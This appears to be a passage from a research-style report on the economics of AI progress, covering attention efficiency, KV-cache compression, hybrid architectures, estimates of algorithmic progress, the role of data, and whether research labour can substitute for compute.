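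Providers reduce the memory problem with speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one fetch from memory can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this makes text generation about three times as fast and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Slow text generation also slows training. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) points out that it is often a bottleneck in reinforcement learning, where a model writes huge numbers of attempts.

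### Waiting times for GPT and Claude models

Epoch AI also measured how the cost of long inputs shows up in commercial models. It sent 262 requests of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, told them to reply with one word, and timed the wait for the first token. It then fitted the curve

wait = α + βx + γx²

where x is the input length in millions of tokens and γ measures the quadratic part. For GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, γ was 8.0 and 10.4. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was close to zero. Claude Opus 5 also looked nearly linear, but its timings were too noisy to be sure. The table shows how long another 10,000 tokens of input would add to the wait.

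| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million | At 10 million (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 s | 0.22 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

Quadratic growth matters little at the lengths people use now. On the fitted curves, Terra starts answering sooner than Sonnet 5 at every length up to 850,000 tokens. At 10 million tokens, however, Terra would take about 14 minutes to start answering and Sonnet 5 just over two minutes. Neither model accepts inputs that long, so these figures are only a rough guide.

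Epoch AI infers from waiting times that Anthropic's models rely much less than OpenAI's on full attention, in which every token attends to all earlier ones. The evidence is indirect, since waiting times also depend on queues and networks. OpenAI may also be starting to rely less on full attention. The part of the waiting time that grows with the square of input length is 59 percent smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, although the newer model is slower on short inputs.

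### Compressed caches and sparse attention

One remedy is to store less per token. Each layer of Kimi K2.6 runs many attention heads in parallel, but the model already stores a single compressed record per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every head. This roughly triples the attention arithmetic when the model generates text, which is worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck.

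DeepSeek has gone further. *DeepSeek-V4* describes merging the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, while keeping the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token and 10 percent as much cache as V3.2, DeepSeek's previous model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor whose layers share cache entries and store them as 4-bit numbers.

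| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 389 kilobytes | 389 gigabytes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 kilobytes | 35 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 kilobytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kilobytes | 0.9 gigabytes |

Some of these models cannot accept a million tokens, and the DeepSeek figures leave out a small extra cache for recent text. Even so, the difference is very large. At the first model's rate, the cache for one user's million tokens would not fit in the 288 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia B300.

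Compression loses some detail because a merged entry cannot preserve everything about each token. DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit numbers. V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, but its smaller size could explain the gap.

The DeepSeek models also use sparse attention. A scoring step that takes little compute picks the cache entries that look most relevant to the new token, and full attention runs only on those. With this and the other changes, V4.1-Flash does only a quarter more arithmetic per generated token with a million tokens of context than with 4,000.

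Sparse attention can lose very little accuracy, but only if its scoring step selects the important parts of the text. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best sparse version stayed within 5 points of full attention up to a million tokens, and at 10 million it scored 63.9 to full attention's 59.9. At a million tokens, a version that selects whole blocks of text scored about 63, while a finer-grained one scored 78.

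### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention removes the growing cache. It replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product, f(q) · f(k), where f is a simple function. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, the model can then keep a running total of the contributions of all earlier tokens in a table of fixed size. Each new token updates the table. Total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while memory use stays constant.

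Linear-attention models store text in a table of fixed size, which cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, so they are poor at exact recall. Most developers therefore build hybrids, commonly with three linear layers for every full-attention layer. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid with a full-attention model trained by the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task tested, used up to 75 percent less cache and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

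*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid used Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that erases the old value stored under a key before writing a new one. The hybrid matched the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 49 percent fewer training tokens. It was slightly worse at code after the main training stage, but later training closed the gap.

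They also fitted scaling laws to smaller models. With the exponents held equal, the hybrid had a data coefficient B of 83.7, compared with 94.9 for the transformer. By my calculation from their formula, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to reduce the data term to the same level. A better architecture can ease a shortage of text as well as a shortage of chips.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had less success with hybrids. According to MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, its early hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. VentureBeat reports that a version in which some layers attended only to nearby text scored 72 on a 128,000-token RULER task, compared with 90 for full attention. MiniMax went back to full attention for M2, then planned sparse attention for M3.

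These results are compatible because hybrids differ. In Merrill and colleagues' tests at a billion parameters, a hybrid using Gated DeltaNet outperformed the transformer, but one using the older Mamba2 design did worse. Kimi K3 uses a newer form of linear attention and has 2.8 trillion parameters, so hybrids can work at very large scale. *Kimi K3* reports that the model still trails the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the gap could have many causes. MiniMax's experience mainly shows that a design that saves compute can pass small tests and fail later, which makes trying new architectures slow and expensive.

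### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts reduces the computation needed in the rest of the network. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts at a time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses 16 billion for each token it generates. It uses only 8 billion for each input token, because most of the input skips the upper half of the layers.

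A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its experts on each token, which saves arithmetic but not memory, since the chips must hold every expert. Chips must also pass tokens to one another when the experts are on different chips. Merrill and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the same amount of arithmetic, such models train only 50 to 80 percent as efficiently as ordinary ones. Kimi K3's developers recommend running it on at least 64 closely connected chips. They attribute a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 to the combined effect of architecture, training and data, so the share due to architecture is unknown.

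### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

A transformer can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it writes its next token, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer handles all the tokens in parallel. Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times. A person can find the ball by following the swaps in order, but a transformer has the same limit on sequential steps however many swaps there are.

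Theorists have shown that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC0, those that certain circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. The hardest versions of the cup problem are complete for a class called NC1, where the depth may grow slowly with the input. If TC0 and NC1 are different, as complexity theorists conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the cup problem in a single pass for every number of swaps. It can still solve short cases, and a deeper network can handle longer ones.

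Merrill and colleagues trained small models on such tasks, written as computer code. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers stayed nearly perfect. The results reversed when the task was to look up one item in a long list, where the Gated DeltaNet model was only 68 percent accurate with 128 items. The hybrid did well on both tasks. It also solved a task that combines them, in which the model must follow swaps to find out which item to look up. Merrill and colleagues proved that neither pure design can solve this combined task for all lengths if the conjecture holds.

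Fast training comes with some limit of this kind. Merrill and colleagues point out that, under another standard conjecture, a network that could solve in one pass every problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently could not process long texts in parallel, so training it on trillions of tokens would be impractically slow.

A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, that note becomes part of its input, and the next pass has to handle only one more swap. A thousand written steps give it a thousand passes in sequence. Theorists have proved that a transformer with enough written steps can carry out any computation that a computer can.

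This makes the impossible possible, but it takes time and memory. At 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 48 minutes, and every token adds to the cache. More efficient attention therefore also makes longer reasoning practical.

### Learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stop changing once the developer releases it. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction while it stays in the context, but the next conversation starts without it. Today's models mostly do not get better at a job over months the way a human employee does.

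The usual substitute is to keep more history in the context. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5, rereading 900,000 stored tokens costs $0.45 per request, compared with $0.05 for 100,000. At 200 requests a day, rereading the larger history would cost an agent's user $90 a day. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, summarises its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, which is cheaper but loses detail.

Researchers have also tried to change the parameters. In 2025 a group at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training examples from a new passage and then trains on them. The model could then answer more questions about the passage from memory, but it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. The same year, researchers at Google proposed Nested Learning, in which parts of a network keep updating at different speeds, and tested it on small models. DeepSeek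 mentions learning during use only as a future possibility that long contexts might support.

The transformer architecture allows a model's parameters to change after release, but updating them can make the model forget what it learned earlier, and serving a separate version to each user would be expensive. If every user of Kimi K2.6 had a personal version, the chips would have to fetch at least 16 gigabytes of parameters per user for each token. If 870 users shared one version, the chips would fetch less than 1 gigabyte per user for each token, including the cache for an 8,000-token input. Small sets of personal add-on parameters would be much cheaper to serve than full personal versions, but they may not hold as much information.

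### How chips and software favour some designs

Transformers replaced LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, partly because LSTMs process text one token at a time and leave parallel chips idle. Linear attention became competitive after researchers found ways to compute its updates in parallel. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention's speed advantage still appears only from about 8,000 tokens of context.

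*KVBuffer* (2026) explains that the main programs for serving language models were designed around the KV cache. One of their most valuable features, prefix caching, reuses stored work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. A KV cache can be cut off at any token, but the table in linear attention mixes all earlier tokens together, so the program has to save copies of the table at suitable points.

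Kimi K3's developers had to write software to support prefix caching, which reuses stored computation when inputs begin with the same text. They charge $0.30 per million input tokens for reused text and $3.00 for new text, and report that more than 90 percent of input in coding work is reused. At 90 percent, the average price is $0.57 per million input tokens. Without prefix caching it would be $3.00, and that increase could easily outweigh the savings from a more efficient architecture.

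Chip design and model design also influence each other. DeepSeek calculated that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of connection speed between chips for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that anything faster is largely wasted, so it advised chipmakers to aim for that ratio. Chips built that way would suit mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's but might suit a very different design less well. Other designs suit small devices better. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) argues that linear attention is essential on such devices because they have so little memory.

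### Is the transformer a ceiling?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that models trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. He wants a new design that learns to predict how the physical world changes and plans with those predictions. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of going wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000.

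The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent and permanent. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, and they do better on hard problems when they write more. Their arrival made Epoch AI's index rise faster, and that improvement came from a new training method, not a new architecture.

The latency measurements also suggest that full attention is not holding back capabilities. GPT-6 Astra, the index's leader in September 2026, seems to depend on full attention, since its waiting times still show a strong quadratic term. It leads even though at least one recent model from Anthropic, the runner-up, appears to use a quite different form of attention.

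New designs have so far reduced the compute models need without changing how quickly they improve with scale. Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference between the scaling exponents of hybrids and transformers. A constant saving still helps when chips are scarce, because a laboratory can train a better model or run more experiments on the hardware it has. Whether a hybrid counts as a new architecture depends partly on how the term is defined, since a hybrid that replaces three-quarters of its attention layers keeps most of the transformer's other parts.

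LeCun's case is stronger for abilities that the index hardly measures, such as handling objects or learning a job over several months. Progress on tasks that fit within one context window cannot show that transformers will manage these. The evidence for a ceiling would be more persuasive if a different design clearly beat transformers on such tasks with the same data and compute.

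## How much better algorithms and data have contributed

New architectures, training methods and data all count as software progress, and researchers compare them by asking how much training compute each one saves.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method gets there with less. The factor saved is the compute-equivalent gain, f(C):

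compute needed with the new method = C / f(C)

If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^19, the gain is 5. A developer using the new method has five times the effective compute of its chips alone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function of C because it may be larger in large runs than in small ones.

Researchers can measure one method's gain over another by training models of several sizes with each, plotting error against compute, and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same error. Few can afford to do this at the scale of the best models, so most estimates of yearly software progress come from records of when models were released, how well they perform, and roughly how much compute their training took.

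### Tracking one level of capability

Researchers can use these records to list the models that reached a chosen level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across capability levels was 16-fold per year, and an average across levels, weighted by Scher's own judgement, was about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

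Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual model can produce an absurd result. One of Scher's capability levels gave a 30,000-fold fall per year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

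A critic objected that the 60-fold figure depended on models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers seem to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Matching such a model with less compute is easy and is little evidence of progress. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so including them explains only part of the result.

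A more serious problem is that the method measures how little compute followers need to catch up. They can train on a stronger model's output, and that model's compute isn't counted in their total. Newer models have also had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute each time they answer. The 60-fold figure may be a fairly good estimate of the fall in compute needed to copy a known capability, but it probably overstates how much further the leading laboratories can get with a given number of chips.

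### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write down a formula linking capability, compute and software, and fit it to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used the capability scores behind Epoch AI's index:

C_m = k log F + b

C_m is again the capability of model m, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Compute and software have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series and each with four models.

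The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If training compute were held fixed, this rate of software progress would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 units.

The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, while using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the gain was only about threefold. This last method tends to underestimate the gain because it attributes some of the improvement from better software to compute.

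In an earlier paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar statistical model to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate, the best known, is that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Their formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. But some laboratories have better methods, and if they also tend to use more compute, the formula misattributes part of their success. Parker Whitfill, an economist, calculated that the true rate of software progress could be up to nine times slower.

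### The range of estimates

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | One capability level | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | One capability level | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (overall view) |

Anson Ho, the lead author of both Ho et al. papers, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but Ho admitted that the number might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study.

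A simple comparison supports a figure of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

The range matters a great deal for rules that cap training compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, compared with less than 14 months if it improves sixtyfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites this range and argues that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds.

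Better software also reduces the compute needed to run trained models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Pooling this with three estimates for training gives about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about this rate matters more than uncertainty about all other inputs combined when forecasting whether AI research could accelerate itself.

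A tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's software would have to be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. But both models are transformers, and Anson Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain such a large gain.

### Testing the inventions one at a time

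Gundlach and colleagues, mainly at MIT, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablation experiments on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

Most of the gains were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps a network's internal numbers in a stable range, so that it comes before each layer's main operation instead of after. A newer optimisation procedure gave a factor of 1.67, a better way of encoding each token's position 1.44, and a new activation function 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5 percent difference.

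Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. For four changes made since the original transformer, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but a network with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. For the whole path from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers, the product was 21.7 but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, since an old part may do worse in a new machine than it did in its own.

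The experiments therefore account for less than a tenfold gain. Multiplying this by published estimates for mixture of experts (2x), better datasets (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) gives a total gain of about 76x. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size on the same web text, with up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. As compute (C) increased, the reducible error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore cuts this error by 19 percent for a transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM.

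The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The same test on a transformer with older components gave an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the newer components reduce compute by about the same factor at any scale.

Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data also matters more in larger runs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised putting most additional compute into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model and dataset should grow together. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the older advice reduces compute efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 40 at 10^25.

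To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

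The first two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

The extrapolation to the 2023 figure spans a factor of roughly 60,000, since the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted at large scale.

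The finding that gains depend on scale is more secure than the 88 percent figure, and it may apply to more inventions than the two in the study. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers on mixture of experts, one estimating a gain of a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2.

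### Why compute and software are not separate limits

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. The usual statistics would still show software improving every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with each larger run. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own figures, where a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

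Part of the measured software progress is thus a result of growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give. If chips ran short, measured software progress would slow too. A forecast that multiplies growth in compute by a historical rate of software progress, treating the two as independent, would therefore underestimate how much the shortage would slow AI progress.

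Compute also affects which ideas researchers find. An invention that helps little in a small training run can look worthless until someone tries it in a large one. Forethought's article argues that larger experiments make such inventions easier to spot, even when they are poorly implemented. If so, limits on the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress more than expected, and efforts to slow it while compute keeps growing would achieve less.

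The same article also gives a reason for caution. If each scale of compute opens up its own set of useful inventions, the past is a poor guide to how many remain at the next scale. Future gains at a fixed level of compute could then be larger or smaller than those of the past decade.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues instead, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Qwen 3 performs far better than Llama 2, which is about two years older, though their architectures and training setups are nearly the same. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3's training data included large amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering that resembled benchmark tasks. Millidge admits having no detailed evidence and suggests testing this by training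 old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, starting with GPT-2's, with public datasets from the same years. They used up to 10^19 FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

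Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44-fold. The yearly gain was also well below the threefold rate in the 2024 study, though the experiment left out synthetic data and most of what laboratories do after pre-training.

These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who did not test datasets. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in the earlier study. Together, the studies suggest that this switch dominated algorithmic progress in the 2010s and that data has mattered more than model design since 2019, at least for small models.

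This is less clear for large models. A small network has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, but mediocre text does less harm to a large one. Forethought's article cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that many design changes are valuable because they keep very large training runs stable, which a small experiment would not show. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by selecting from a fixed stock of text.

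Byrnes roughly estimated why it became cheaper to train a model as good as GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 a small open project called nanochat had matched it for $73. Byrnes suggests that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8, cheaper hardware by 6, better learning algorithms by 5 and more efficient use of the chips by 2.5, which together give the 600-fold saving. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total.

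### Better models without larger training runs

Capabilities improved quickly in 2025 although training compute grew little. Inventions that work better at larger scale cannot easily explain this, because their gains grow only when training runs do. Anson Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

Reasoning training also contributed a large part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improved the first reasoning models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though they used much more computation per answer. Reasoning training is hard to classify as either an algorithm or data. Millidge counts it as the main true algorithmic advance of recent years, but points out that it relies on datasets and on models that already succeed at some of the tasks.

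Reasoning training may also depend on scale. According to Forethought's article, small models trained this way plateau at a much lower level than large ones, although nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute. The better data and methods of 2025 may also have needed more chips for experiments, even though the final training runs grew little.

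## Whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another

Developers often make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. When training text is scarce, for example, they can use extra compute to train on it repeatedly, rewrite it or train a larger network on it. The more they rely on such a substitution, the more of the second input they need for the same gain, and some substitutions eventually stop working.

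In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that public pre-training data has improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without knowing any law or medicine, so laboratories have in effect used chips and staff time to produce better data. This does not work where nobody can score the result. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model cannot cheat. Patel replies that AI research has plenty of sound measures, such as prediction error on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. These measure general learning ability well, but they cannot replace missing records of skilled work in a field like medicine.

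Developers can also let a model think for longer instead of using a better one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, tested this by making Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model then used its experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, a gain that would otherwise have taken about six weeks of progress in new models. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Total cost rose by 53 percent, and a newer model, Opus 5.5, did about as well for 30 percent less than Opus 5.0 with longer thinking.

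Running more copies of a model can also substitute for using a better one. Cunningham and colleagues infer from earlier research that one more point on Epoch AI's capability index is worth about as much as 16 to 35 percent more copies. At that rate, making up for a ten-point gap would take 4.5 to 20 times as many copies. The estimate is very rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

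A laboratory short of chips could also skip experiments whose results it can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' accuracy is about halfway between that of guessing that the score will stay the same and the limit set by random variation between runs. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, models will close 90 percent of that gap by late 2030.

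### Researchers and chips at four laboratories

The substitution that matters most for the pace of AI progress is between research labour and compute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily one replaces the other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

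Their method relies on prices. When wages rise relative to the price of computation, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the laboratory responds by doubling its compute per person, σ is one.

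Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and computing prices from cloud rental rates. They took average wages at DeepMind and OpenAI from financial statements for some years, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Laboratories rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

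The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute goes with six times as much compute per person, and research labour can largely replace chips.

Their second version accounts for the growth of models. A researcher in 2024 may have needed far larger experiments than in 2016 to learn anything useful about the best models, so Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

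| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar. But when they calculated computing prices differently, the raw-compute estimate of the elasticity fell below one, where a fixed supply of chips would cap research. The cap would be loose, since with equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow unlimited labour to raise research effort about 300-fold.

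### Why the two estimates disagree

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade, and laboratories bought far more of it per person, as buyers do when two goods are close substitutes. However, training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute despite this, which suggests that other inputs cannot easily replace it.

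Neither version is convincing. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute should have left the elasticity unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The frontier-scale version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute in every year, which also fixed the number of frontier-scale experiments. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 suggests that the one-third ratio is far too low. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

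The disagreement is about how small an experiment can be and still be informative about the largest models. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs that use a thousandth of the compute, they can do a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. But the benefits of some inventions appear only in large runs, so small tests would miss them.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

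### Human researchers

The number of people at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The world's stock of AI chips grew at a similar pace, so there is no clear sign that staff numbers fell behind. However, these counts include sales and office staff, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of training a model.

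Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Extra researchers may also be unable to substitute for the best ones. Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model of research counts everyone in interchangeable units. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing a strong AI model with many copies of a weak one.

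AI systems now write much of the code that researchers used to write, so human judgment makes up more of the remaining work. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news summary of a discussion between three AI researchers, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that teams for the later stages of training need many people because humans must decide how a model should behave in countless situations. A laboratory cannot speed up these decisions just by adding chips.

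### The feedback loop when AI does the research

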